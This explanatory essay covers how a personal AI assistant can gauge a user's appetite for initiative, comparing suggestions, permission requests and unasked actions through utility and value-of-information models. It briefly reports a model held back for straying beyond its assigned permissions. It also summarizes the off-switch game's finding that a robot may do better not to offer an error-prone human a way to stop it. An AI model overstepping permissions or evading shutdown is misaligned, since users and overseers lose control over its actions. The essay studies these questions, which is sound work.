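# Suggestions and permission requests as a way for an assistant to learn how much initiative a user wants

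## What it means to learn a user's appetite for initiative by asking

A personal AI assistant works inside a user's own accounts, where it reads their mail, keeps their calendar, drafts replies, and books and buys things. Assistants used to wait for commands, but several current ones also start work unprompted, so someone has to determine how much of this each user wants. Users differ a lot, and a new user usually hasn't told the assistant their preference. The assistant can find out by acting and watching the reaction, or by making suggestions and asking permission first. Designers mostly assume the assistant can learn with less trouble by asking. Asking is plainly less dangerous than acting, but it is harder to say how much an answer reveals about what the user would accept without being asked.

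Suppose Ines has just connected her email and calendar to a new assistant. On Tuesday a client writes to propose a call on Thursday at ten, when Ines has her weekly check-in with a colleague, Tomasz. The calendar shows that Tomasz is free on Friday. Should the assistant move the check-in?

Ines could be using a product already on the market. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes an agent that connects to a user's email and calendar, and that shows the user what it plans to do and waits for approval before it sends an email or buys something. OpenAI's agents, called dots, can do part of an errand unprompted and ask before doing the rest. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), a dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

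### From silence to silent action

With the Thursday clash the assistant has roughly five options.

| Behaviour | What happens to the clash |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing. Ines finds the clash herself, or doesn't. |
| Suggestion | A note beside the client's email offers Friday at eleven for the check-in. Nothing changes unless Ines takes it up. |
| Permission request | The assistant prepares the change and holds it until Ines approves or refuses. |
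| Acting, then reporting | The assistant moves the check-in and tells Ines afterwards. |
| Silent action | The assistant moves the check-in. Ines learns of it when she next looks at Thursday. |

Acting and then reporting is still an autonomous action, since Ines had no say beforehand, but the report gives her an easy chance to object. If the assistant acts without reporting, it may hear nothing from her, which could mean that she approves or that she hasn't noticed. Two other moves fall outside this range. The assistant asks a clarifying question ("Which of these two meetings matters more?") before it has settled on an action, and a standing permission ("Move internal check-ins whenever a client needs the slot") lets it act without asking in future.

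Researchers divide the range of initiative differently. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, built a browser assistant with three settings, Silence, Ask and Assist, and let users decide separately what it could perceive. Participants in their 16-person study could let it watch the screen and listen to their speech while keeping it on Ask or Silence. So letting an assistant see something is poor evidence that a user is willing to let it act.

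Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer (who has only activity logs and an off-switch). They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step. So the assistant can't infer from its skill at rescheduling how often Ines wants it to reschedule. But their levels describe a whole agent, and Ines probably wants different amounts of initiative for different tasks. She might be glad if the assistant filed newsletters without telling her, but furious if it emailed a client without her approval. A description of her appetite for initiative therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of action and the context.

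### Wanting the result and wanting it unasked

Whether Ines wants her check-in moved is her outcome preference, and whether she wants the assistant to move it without asking first is her initiative preference. Suppose the assistant makes a permission request, such as "Shall I move your check-in with Tomasz to Friday at eleven?" If she approves, the assistant learns that she wanted this meeting moved. But her approval is equally consistent with her being happy to find it already moved and with her agreeing because the assistant had the courtesy to ask.

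Suppose a hundred new users get that request and eighty approve. Of those eighty, perhaps seventy would rather the assistant just did it next time, or perhaps only ten would. The approval rate is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many users want the assistant to act without asking. A high approval rate in a coding assistant's logs is ambiguous in the same way.

A refusal shows the assistant that one action was unwanted, but not whether similar actions would be. If Ines wants the check-in kept on Thursday, moving it unasked would have been overreach, an action beyond what she asked for or would have accepted. The assistant still doesn't know whether she would mind it moving some other internal meeting. It learns even less when she merely dismisses a suggestion. Before building their browser assistant, Khan and colleagues ran sessions in which a researcher posed as an AI and offered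 unprompted help to 14 people exploring a data dashboard. Participants took up the help in 38 of 70 cases. In the other 32, the help was often of a familiar, usable kind, but it came at the wrong moment, or the supposed AI should have asked first or kept quiet. A system that logged those 32 cases as "user does not want this kind of help" would have been wrong about many of them. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) gives the same warning about dismissals and adds that accepting help does not prove it did the user any good.

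Meta's rule for its agent is that "Each yes covers only what you approved." Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* (2026) recommends much the same to users of OpenAI's agents. Approving one message gives no permission to send later ones, and a budget is a limit on spending rather than an instruction to buy. This is the most cautious way to read a yes. It protects Ines from overreach, but if she would happily hand over the whole chore, she will keep answering the same question every few weeks. To avoid this, the assistant has to ask, "Should I move check-ins like this without asking in future?" That question addresses how much initiative she wants, but she has to answer it before she has lived with the result.

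An assistant can also get every outcome right and still misjudge how much initiative a user wants. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that complete tasks correctly but frustrate people with excessive confirmations, and its test environment scores the manner of an interaction separately from task accuracy.

Some of what looks like a fixed preference for initiative may be a reaction to whatever the person is using at the time. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people who had to press a button for help wanted the AI to step in when they struggled, whereas one person whose AI stepped in on a timer would have preferred a button. None of them knew that the other version existed. In *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026), one participant accepted suggestions but would have found a constant stream of them disruptive, while another believed that AI could handle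 everything. Receptiveness also shifted with the phase of the task.

### What a probe costs and what it buys

The assistant faces what statisticians and computer scientists call the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation. Exploiting means doing whatever looks best on present information, while exploring means choosing something partly to learn from it. If the assistant keeps leaving the calendar alone because that looks safest, it will never discover that Ines hates shuffling meetings and would love to hand over the job. A probe is any suggestion, question or action that the assistant uses partly to learn about her.

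Whether a probe was a good idea depends on four quantities. The first is the interruption burden, which is the time and attention the probe takes from Ines and the annoyance it causes her. The second is the harm from overreach, if the assistant does something she would not have accepted. The third is help forgone, the useful work left undone because the assistant held back or was waiting for an answer. The fourth, weighed against the other three, is the information gained, which is useful only if it changes what the assistant does later. If the assistant would always check before writing to a client, whatever Ines told it, then asking whether she minds provides no useful information.

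Asking permission reduces the risk of overreach but is fairly certain to interrupt the user. Staying silent avoids both problems but forgoes the chance to help. Moving the check-in and then telling Ines tests her appetite for initiative more directly than asking does. She reacts to an actual unasked move, and her "thanks" or "please don't do that again" is evidence that no permission request can produce. Asking may therefore do less harm each time but also teach the assistant less. Expected-utility calculations can show which effect matters more, given how bad each outcome would be.

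How much harm overreach does depends heavily on whether the user can undo the action. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of an assistant for buying cinema tickets, recommends that the assistant propose an action and get confirmation before committing the user to anything, and act alone only on steps the user can easily reverse. The user can move a check-in with Tomasz back on Wednesday, but can't unsend an email declining the client's call. OpenAI sets a similar limit on its agents. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026), a dot doing unprompted research can read connected sources and save private notes but cannot send messages, and a user's own rules cannot lift that limit. Overreach hurts developers too. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra,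 after a safety executive at the company judged that it fell slightly short on keeping to its assigned tasks and permissions.

The value of asking also depends on why the assistant is unsure. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, distinguish a lack of data about a user from a preference that varies. An assistant might estimate a 70% chance that Ines wants the move, based either on months of her own choices or on what people in general do. If the estimate comes from other people's habits, asking her could teach the assistant a lot. But with months of her own choices to go on, the remaining uncertainty may be there because she decides differently from week to week, for reasons that never appear in her calendar, and further questions will not produce a stable answer. For that case, An and colleagues propose, without experimental evidence, that the assistant stop looking for one preferred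 action, pick whichever option is easiest to reverse, and ask only when the consequences are substantial.

### The two thresholds of 1993

The idea of handing over initiative by degrees is older than language models. In 1993 Maes and Kozierok, in *Learning Interface Agents*, described email and calendar agents that learned by watching their user. The agent stored each situation (who sent an invitation, what it clashed with, and so on) together with what the user did about it. For a new situation it looked up the most similar stored cases, five for example, and gave each possible action a score: the sum of $1/d$ over the cases in which the user had taken that action, where $d$ is the distance between the old case and the new one. The highest score became the prediction. The agent then computed its confidence as

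$$\left(1-\frac{d_{\text{pred}}/n_{\text{pred}}}{d_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}\right)\times\frac{n_{\text{total}}}{N}$$

Here $d_{\text{pred}}$ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the nearest case with a different action. $n_{\text{pred}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ are the numbers of close cases in each group, $n_{\text{total}}$ is their sum, and $N$ is the number of cases considered. Negative results count as zero. Confidence is high when many close cases have the predicted action.

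The user set two thresholds for this number. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent offered its prediction as a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without approval and kept a list of its actions that the user could read at any time. Users could set different thresholds for different actions and require more confidence for those that were hard to reverse. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992), a companion paper on the calendar agent, describes a hypothetical user who lets the agent act alone only on meetings that are still some way off. Kozierok and Maes planned to show users a graph of the agent's right and wrong predictions to help them set the thresholds and delegate more as their trust grew.

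The published test of the agents used several months of simulated meeting requests within a hypothetical research group. Wrong predictions became much rarer over time, and confidence in correct ones rose. This is decent evidence that the agents could learn scheduling habits, but no one in the test experienced an agent acting without being asked.

Confidence in this design measures how well the agent predicts what Ines would do, not whether she wants the agent to do it for her. After fifty accepted invitations from her director, the agent can be nearly certain that she would accept the fifty-first, but she may still want to accept it herself. Only the two thresholds represent how much initiative she wants, and learning never changes them. The agent adds her feedback to its stored examples instead. Suppose she reads the report, agrees that the check-in had to move, and objects only that the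 agent didn't warn her. One way the agent learns from a complaint is by storing the right action for that situation. That action is still "move it", so the new example would tend to raise the agent's confidence and make another unasked move more likely.

The design does let Ines state fairly directly how much initiative she wants, by setting a threshold. But she has to turn a feeling about delegation into a number for each kind of action, and remember to revise those numbers.

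Five years later, Fleming and Cohen's *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* pointed out a different weakness of the two-threshold agent, which is that it tends to do nothing in unclear cases. Their example is an email about a hockey pool from someone named David Fleming. The user files David's messages in one folder and hockey messages in another. The folder for David scores 2.272 and the hockey folder 2.201, so confidence is about 0.04 if all four stored messages count as close, and the agent leaves the message where it is. Fleming and Cohen's agent would consider asking the user. It weighs how close the scores are, how important the actions are and how often it has recently bothered the user, and it opens a dialogue if the result exceeds a "bother" threshold. Otherwise, the question stays in a box on the screen until the user chooses to answer it.

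Their agent comes closer to learning how much initiative the user wants. After the user picks a folder, it proposes a general rule for such messages, which the user can accept, edit or reject. Accepting a rule comes close to granting a standing permission. The agent would also monitor its own record and suggest when to change the thresholds. However, that record compares predictions with what the user did, so it again tracks outcomes, and the user also has to choose the bother threshold.

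Products on sale in 2026 still rely mostly on settings to establish how much initiative a user wants. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) describes rules that let users specify which actions a dot may take independently, which need approval and which it may never take. Meta lets users choose how often Muse checks in and, for tasks other than purchases, how long a permission lasts. *Deep Personalization* (2026) instead describes a desktop assistant that infers these preferences. It summarizes its observations of a user in statements that link what the person is trying to do with how they like to be helped, for instance that they want drafts to review, or guidance rather than a silent takeover.

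### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use decision theory to work out when a question is worth asking, and probability models to calculate how far a yes should shift the estimate of how much initiative a user wants and what happens as questions accumulate. Both methods need numbers that only real users can supply. Simulated users are language models that play a person with preferences fixed in advance, so a tester knows the right answer and can check the assistant against it. They show only the irritation that the tester writes in. Experiments with people can measure irritation, attention and careless approval, usually in short sessions where participants have little at stake. Logs from deployed assistants cover months of real work and record what users clicked, but not what they would have accepted if the assistant had never asked. Researchers can ask users about that directly in a survey,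 but the answers will be about an imagined situation.

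## Decision theory: when asking costs less than acting to find out

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how a program can decide whether to act on a guess about what its user wants, ask first, or do nothing. The program calculates the expected utility of each option, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and picks the option with the highest. Horvitz used this method in LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that ran alongside the Outlook email and calendar software. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether they wanted an appointment, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft for them to check.

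### From one probability to two thresholds

Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the action. In Horvitz's notation, $A$ is acting, $\neg A$ is doing nothing and $D$ (for dialog) is asking. $G$ means that the user has the goal that the action serves, and $\neg G$ that they don't. So $u(A,\neg G)$ is the utility of acting for someone who didn't want it. The three expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

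$$EU(\text{ask}) = p\,u(D,G) + (1-p)\,u(D,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\text{nothing}) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

On a graph against $p$, each of these is a straight line, and the best option at any $p$ is whichever line is highest there. Asking someone who wants the action is usually worth slightly less than simply doing it, because the question takes up their time. Asking someone who doesn't want it is usually much better than doing it anyway. The line for asking therefore tends to be highest somewhere in the middle. Setting neighbouring lines equal and solving for $p$ gives the two points at which the best option changes:

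$$p_{\text{ask}} = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(D,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(D,\neg G)]+[u(D,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

$$p_{\text{act}} = \frac{u(D,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(D,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(D,G)]}$$

The program keeps quiet when the probability that the user wants the action is below $p_{\text{ask}}$, acts when it is above $p_{\text{act}}$, and asks when it is in between. $p_{\text{ask}}$ depends on how annoying a pointless question is compared with how useful a welcome one is. $p_{\text{act}}$ depends on how much damage a question prevents compared with the small loss from asking someone who would have said yes.

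Maes and Kozierok's agents also had two thresholds, but users had to choose the numbers without any way to derive them. LookOut derived its thresholds from utilities, which represent how good or bad each outcome would be. It started with default utilities, and users could change these or set the two thresholds directly. As with the older agents, learning changed the estimate of $p$ but not the thresholds. Horvitz trained LookOut's text classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar, and LookOut kept adding examples by recording whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message.

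The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. On a large screen it can be less sure, because a needless calendar window covers less of the user's work. Someone in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold for stepping in at all. Horvitz found from several users' records that people wanted more time to read a long email before accepting help with it, so LookOut waited longer before offering.

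### A worked example

Suppose the assistant is considering an email to decline the client's request to call Ines on Thursday at ten. The utilities below are only illustrative.

| | Ines wants the call turned down | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Send the email unasked | +10 | −40 |
| Ask her first | +8 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The question takes 2 units of her time and attention whatever her answer. The expected utilities are $50p-40$ for sending the email, $10p-2$ for asking and 0 for doing nothing. Asking beats doing nothing when $p$ is above 0.2, and sending the email beats asking when $p$ is above 0.95. If the assistant couldn't ask, it would send the email when $p$ is above 0.8 and otherwise do nothing. So being able to ask changes what it does when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.95. It asks instead of doing nothing up to 0.8, and instead of sending the email unasked above that.

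At even odds, asking is worth 3 and sending the email is worth −15. The assistant learns whether Ines wanted to put the client off either way, so asking is better by 18 units. Her answer doesn't reveal whether she would have minded the email going out unasked. With these numbers, the usual belief in its simplest form, that asking is a better way to find out than acting, is correct.

### When acting is the cheaper probe

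Nearly all of that 18-unit advantage comes from the −40. Suppose the assistant is instead considering moving the check-in with Tomasz, with the other utilities unchanged, and Ines can undo an unwanted move at a cost of $x$. At even odds, moving it is worth $5-x/2$ and asking is still worth 3. If undoing the move costs less than 4, the assistant finds out more cheaply by acting. For other probabilities, acting is better when

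$$x < 2+\frac{2p}{1-p}$$

The limit rises from 4 at even odds to 10 at $p=0.8$ and 20 at $p=0.9$. If the loss from undoing the move is less than 2.5, asking is not the best choice at any probability, because acting beats asking wherever asking beats silence.

LookOut was close to this situation. The most it did on its own was open a window with a draft appointment, which a user who didn't want it could close. Horvitz's equations apply just as well to an assistant that emails clients, but his example gives little idea of how much the outcomes can differ.

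The calculation also depends on whether Ines notices the move. If she doesn't, she may turn up on Thursday for a check-in that Tomasz thinks is on Friday, and $x$ is then much higher than the effort of moving the entry back. Reporting the move promptly helps keep it easy to undo.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, extend Horvitz's analysis to any number of options. Each option has its own straight line, and the thresholds are the points where the highest line changes from one option to another. They also add the value of waiting, which the zeros in the bottom row of the table leave out. An assistant that does nothing now can still step in later, when it may know more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ines will make her wishes plain within the hour without being asked, such as by telling Tomasz that she is looking forward to Thursday, and that the delay does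 no harm. If she does, the assistant gets the right result without a question, which is worth 5 on average. If she doesn't, it can ask then, which is worth 3. Waiting is therefore worth 4 on average, compared with 3 for asking now.

Tang and colleagues also treat permission as a hard limit. In their model, the assistant keeps a record of what the user has authorized, and only verified consent changes it. If Ines has never authorized emails to clients, the assistant must ask or stay silent even at $p=0.99$. Her past approvals can make the assistant more confident about what she wants, but no number of them creates a standing permission.

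### What an answer is worth

A question is useful because the assistant can decide better once it has the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the gain from a question $q$ as

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y\mid q)\,\max_a EU(a\mid y)\;-\;\max_a EU(a)$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible answers and $a$ over the actions open to the assistant. The sum is the value the assistant can expect if it hears the answer and then chooses the best action. The last term is the value it can expect if it decides now. The difference between them is the value of information, and the assistant should ask only when this exceeds the cost of the question.

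In the example of the client's call, the assistant that decides now at even odds will leave the email unsent, for a utility of 0. If it could hear Ines's answer for free, half the time it would send a welcome email worth 10, and half the time it would do nothing. That averages 5, so the value of information is 5. Subtract the question's cost of 2 and the result is 3, the figure that Horvitz's formula gave for asking. The same calculation at other probabilities gives this:

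| Probability that Ines wants the email sent | Best choice without asking | Value of information | After the question's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Do nothing (0) | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | Do nothing (0) | 5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | Either (0) | 8 | 6 |
| 0.9 | Send it (5) | 4 | 2 |
| 0.97 | Send it (8.5) | 1.2 | −0.8 |

Ines's answer is most useful when the assistant thinks there is a 0.8 probability that she wants the email sent, because sending and not sending are then equally good. At 0.5 the assistant is less sure what she wants, but not sending is clearly the better choice. An assistant that asks whenever it is least certain what the user wants will therefore ask at the wrong times.

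Dong and colleagues make a related criticism of agents that ask whenever their confidence drops below a fixed level. This rule ignores the stakes, so someone has to retune it for each task. Their tests include a guessing game that awards 1 point for naming the right animal and a medical version that awards 10 for the right diagnosis. The same level of doubt justifies more effort from the user in the medical version because more depends on the answer.

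To use the formula, the agent prompts a language model to estimate how likely each possible user intention is. It drafts some yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, simulates the user's possible answers to each, and re-estimates the probabilities after every simulated answer. It then asks the user the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value.

Leaving aside the burden of asking, the value of information is never negative, because an assistant can always ignore an answer and do what it would have done anyway. The value is zero if no possible answer would change what the assistant does. Tang and colleagues mention that such a question can still have value as politeness. Ines may like being consulted about her clients even when her reply is certain. That benefit is part of the utility of asking but is unrelated to learning.

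### Answers that pay off later

Horvitz's thresholds include only the benefit of asking on the present occasion. At $p=0.1$, asking Ines about the client has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 2, so the assistant should not ask. But if one answer would settle every future clash of this kind, it would bring a benefit of 1 each time, and the total would exceed the cost of asking by the third occasion. If the answer covered twenty occasions, asking would be worthwhile from $p=0.01$ to $p=0.9975$, instead of from 0.2 to 0.95. This works only if the question is about something that recurs, such as "Should I protect your check-ins from client calls?", which could settle dozens of calls, rather than "Shall I turn down this call?", which settles one.

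In 2007 Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, put later benefits into a formula. They were working on BusyBody, a program that learned to predict when its user was too busy to interrupt. It learned partly from pop-up questions, and another program could use its predictions to decide whether to deliver a message alert at once or hold it back. Kapoor and Horvitz define the value of a probe over the next $k$ alerts as

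$$VOP_k = k\,(EVS_{\text{new}}-EVS)-C_{\text{probe}}$$

$EVS$ is the average benefit per message the user gets from the current system. $EVS_{\text{new}}$ is the average benefit they can expect once the system has learned from the answer, and $C_{\text{probe}}$ is the cost of interrupting them to ask. Since the system doesn't yet know the answer, it retrains its model once for each possible reply, calculates the benefit in each case, and weights the results by how likely each reply seems. It asks the user when $VOP_k$ is at least zero. With a large $k$ it asks many questions early on, when there is most time to benefit from the answers, and with a small $k$ it seldom asks.

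Kapoor and Horvitz compared the rule with asking whenever the model was unsure and with asking at random half the time. They used two weeks of recorded activity from each of two colleagues, a program manager and a developer, who had already reported when they were busy. The table shows the gains after subtracting the cost of the questions, in units that Kapoor and Horvitz chose.

| Rule for asking | Manager: questions | Manager: net gain | Developer: questions | Developer: net gain |
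|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of probing | 6 | 100 | 3 | 66 |
| When unsure | 88 | −371 | 24 | −79 |
| At random | 169 | −812 | 36 | −200 |

The manager's 82 extra questions under the "when unsure" rule did not improve the model's accuracy, which was 66.7%, compared with 67.9% with six questions. The test replayed old data from two people and assumed a penalty of 8 for interrupting someone busy and 1 for interrupting someone who isn't, so the size of the gains means little. It does show that a system can count benefits far into the future and still ask very rarely, because it may learn most of what it can use from a few well-chosen questions.

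Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, apply similar reasoning to agents that book, shop and schedule for the same person over many tasks. In their example, asking which seat someone prefers carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing the answer improves each later booking by 0.05. Four bookings would gain 0.20, which outweighs the penalty. But an agent that considers only the current task will never ask, even for someone who flies every week, because no single booking gains enough to justify the question.

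Wang and colleagues then measured how common such cases were among simulated users, each with 20 tasks to come. Of the unknown preferences that were worth asking about, 34.4% were worth it only because the agent could reuse the answer. An agent that considered only a question's benefit to the current task obtained 5.1% of these preferences. Their own agent, which adds up the expected benefit over later tasks, obtained 80.3%. That was probably too many, because an idealized agent that knew the hidden answers and the future tasks, and chose its questions to maximize net benefit, obtained only 44.9%. The idealized agent also never asked about one of these preferences before the first task that needed it. So an assistant can take later benefits into account without starting with a long list of questions.

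If asking and acting would teach the assistant the same thing about Ines, the later benefit is the same for both, and asking stays ahead by 18 in the case of the client's email. Acting can catch up only if it teaches more. Suppose that sending the email unasked would also show that Ines is happy for the assistant to send such emails without checking. The assistant could then skip the question whenever it was already sure that she wanted an email sent, saving 2 units each time. It would need nine such occasions to recover the 18, and more if there was a fair chance that she would turn out to mind. If an action is as easy to undo as moving the check-in, acting may not be behind in the first place.

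### Corrections as answers

Most formal work on clarifying questions assumes that the conversation ends when the assistant acts. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, drop that assumption. They model the conversation as an assistance game, in which the assistant and the user share a goal but only the user knows it. The user makes a request, and at each turn the assistant either asks a question or acts. In one version, its action is final. In the other, the user can accept what the assistant did or correct it, and a correction, like an answer to a question, is evidence about the goal.

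Their method, REVOIR, compares two values. Leaving out some notation, they are

$$V_{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}[\,V_{\text{act}}\text{ after the answer}\,]-C(\text{question})-C(\text{answer})$$

$$V_{\text{act}} = R_{\text{now}}+\mathbb{E}[\,R_{\text{next}}-C(\text{correction})\,]$$

$R_{\text{now}}$ is the expected reward from acting immediately, minus the cost of the action. $R_{\text{next}}$ is the reward from acting again after a correction. The second term of $V_{\text{act}}$ is zero if the user is satisfied or no correction is possible. The assistant asks only if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is higher than $V_{\text{act}}$.

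Suppose Ines has told the assistant to move her check-in to Friday, but not whether she wants it at eleven or at three. The assistant thinks either time is equally likely. The right time is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and a question and its answer together cost 2. If the assistant's choice is final, guessing is worth 5 and asking is worth 8, so it should ask. If Ines can correct a wrong guess at a cost of $c$, she ends up with the right time either way, and guessing is worth $10-c/2$. When a correction costs 1, guessing is worth 9.5 and asking is still worth 8, so the assistant should guess. The break-even cost of a correction is 4, as it was for undoing the unwanted move, because in both cases asking always costs 2 and a guess is wrong only half the time.

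How much the assistant learns from a correction depends on how the user makes it. Say there are five free slots on Friday, all equally likely to be the one Ines wants. If she replies "No, three o'clock", the assistant learns as much as it would have by asking, and guessing is better as long as the reply costs her less than 2.5. If she just presses undo, the assistant can rule out only one of the five slots and will probably have to ask after all, so guessing is better only if the undo costs her less than 0.5. An assistant meant to learn by acting therefore needs an easy way for the user to say what was wrong.

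In tests with simulated users, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it. REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't plan a series of questions or consider how an answer could help with future tasks. To keep the calculation manageable, it works with a handful of guesses at the user's intention, which a language model proposes and scores. In the question-answering test, a message is penalized only when it exceeds a set number of words, so a short question is never penalized for bad timing. The reward for a wrong result is zero rather than negative. The cost function could include harm from a wrong action, but the mistakes in this test were poor answers to factual questions, and the user could simply reject them. The finding that asking has no automatic advantage should carry over to moving check-ins, but it doesn't justify sending the client's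 email first and waiting for complaints.

OpenAI gives its models similar advice in a published rule on clarifying questions, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces. The model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. Instead of asking a trivial question, it may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. It should usually attempt the request and mention what further information would help. The rule makes an exception for mistakes that are harmful or hard to reverse, such as a mistaken financial transaction or a text meant for a spouse that goes to an ex.

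### Known costs, stable preferences and truthful answers

All these calculations need costs that a real assistant would have to guess. Dong and colleagues give their agent a fixed cost per question, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the assistant knows the user's cost function. A wrong guess can change when the assistant should ask. If a question really costs Ines 6 instead of 2, the range in which the assistant should ask about the client's call shrinks from 0.2–0.95 to 0.6–0.85. If it costs her 8, the assistant should never ask, since no answer is worth more than that. BusyBody partly learns the cost by predicting whether the user is busy, but Kapoor and Horvitz still had to decide how much worse it is to interrupt a busy person. None of these three methods assigns a higher cost to the tenth question of the day than to the first, although Fleming and Cohen's much older agent did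 take account of how recently it had bothered the user.

Counting later benefits also assumes that an answer stays true. If Ines's answer has a one-in-ten chance of going out of date between one occasion and the next, it will be good for ten occasions on average, however long she keeps the assistant. An outdated answer can also do harm. If the assistant keeps turning down clients because Ines once told it to, each unwelcome email is a loss of 40. Kapoor and Horvitz had BusyBody estimate future benefits from a moving window of recent activity, to keep up with changing habits. In another 2007 paper, *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning*, they point out that old answers can become informative again when the context switches back. For example, Ines might guard her check-ins at the end of every quarter and give them up freely in between, so an assistant that overwrites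 her old answer each time would have to keep asking.

The last assumption is that users mean what they answer. Donmez and Carbonell (2008) noted that research on active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to ask a person about, usually assumes that the person is never wrong, always replies, and gives replies that are free or always cost the same. The case for asking permission is strongest under similar conditions. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. Proposing and waiting is formally a permission request, although their subject is whether a robot would let people switch it off. They prove that if the human decides rationally and waiting has no drawback, proposing is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better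 whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human.

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human make mistakes, the guarantee no longer holds. If the robot is fairly sure what is good for a person who often chooses badly, it does better not to ask. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. That is reasonable for someone who thinks about each request, but not for someone who clicks "approve" by reflex regardless of the stakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also analyses error-prone humans, but it leaves for future work the kind of repeated requests a personal assistant makes.

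Asking is worth less if the user approves requests carelessly. In the example of the client's email, asking was worth 3 at even odds because Ines always stopped an email she didn't want. If she mistakenly approves a fraction $m$ of the unwanted ones, asking is worth $3-20m$. At 15% that is 0, the same as neither asking nor sending the email. If she approves everything, asking is worth −17, which is worse than sending the email unasked, because the same unwanted emails go out and she also has to answer the questions.

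## Probability models: what a yes or a no reveals, and how questions wear out

Even a careful, honest yes can leave the assistant unsure how much initiative a user wants. Suppose Omar and Lena both want their internal check-ins moved whenever a client needs the slot. Omar would be happy for the assistant to move them without asking. Lena wants to approve each move first, because she often knows something about a colleague's week that isn't in the calendar. Both say yes when the assistant asks, "Shall I move this check-in to Friday?"

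### What it costs to tell two users apart

The assistant doesn't know whether Ines is like Omar or like Lena. Here are some invented utilities:

| | Like Omar | Like Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Move the check-in unasked | +10 | −20 |
| Ask permission first | +8 | +8 |

At even odds, moving the check-in unasked is worth −5 and asking is worth 8, so finding out by acting is worth 13 less than asking. Suppose Ines's reaction then shows clearly whether she is like Omar or Lena. If she is like Omar, the assistant can stop asking and gain 2 at every later clash, but if she is like Lena, it keeps asking and gains nothing. The average gain is 1 per clash, so making up the 13 takes 13 more clashes, or more than a year at one clash a month.

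The assistant could instead ask for standing permission: "Shall I do these without asking in future?" Suppose this adds 3 units of burden to the usual request and Ines answers truthfully. The assistant then learns exactly what it would have learned by acting, and the benefit makes up for the added burden after 3 clashes.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had about 200 people train an imaginary assistant by deciding what personal data it could share with various tools. Participants could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". For a work calendar, 43.8% of answers were "always" and 47.4% were "yes, but ask me next time". For work email, the figures were 27.7% and 53.6%. A plain yes-or-no prompt would have shown 91% approval for the calendar and 81% for email, but not that half of the calendar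 approvals and two-thirds of the email approvals came from people who wanted the assistant to ask again. These were choices about data in made-up scenarios, but they suggest that even odds are a fair starting guess for Ines.

The four options also combine the direct question with the permission request, so the user answers both with one click. Wu and colleagues predicted a participant's permission decisions with 66.9% accuracy without any history, and answers to one to four earlier queries improved this by 10.8%.

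### Forty approvals or three direct answers

Real answers are less tidy. Omar will refuse a move now and then, and Lena, who looks harder at each one, will probably refuse a little more often. Suppose Omar says yes 97% of the time and Lena 90%. Each yes is then slight evidence that Ines is like Omar. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(\text{Omar}\mid\text{yes})}{P(\text{Lena}\mid\text{yes})}=\frac{P(\text{Omar})}{P(\text{Lena})}\times\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{Omar})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{Lena})}$$

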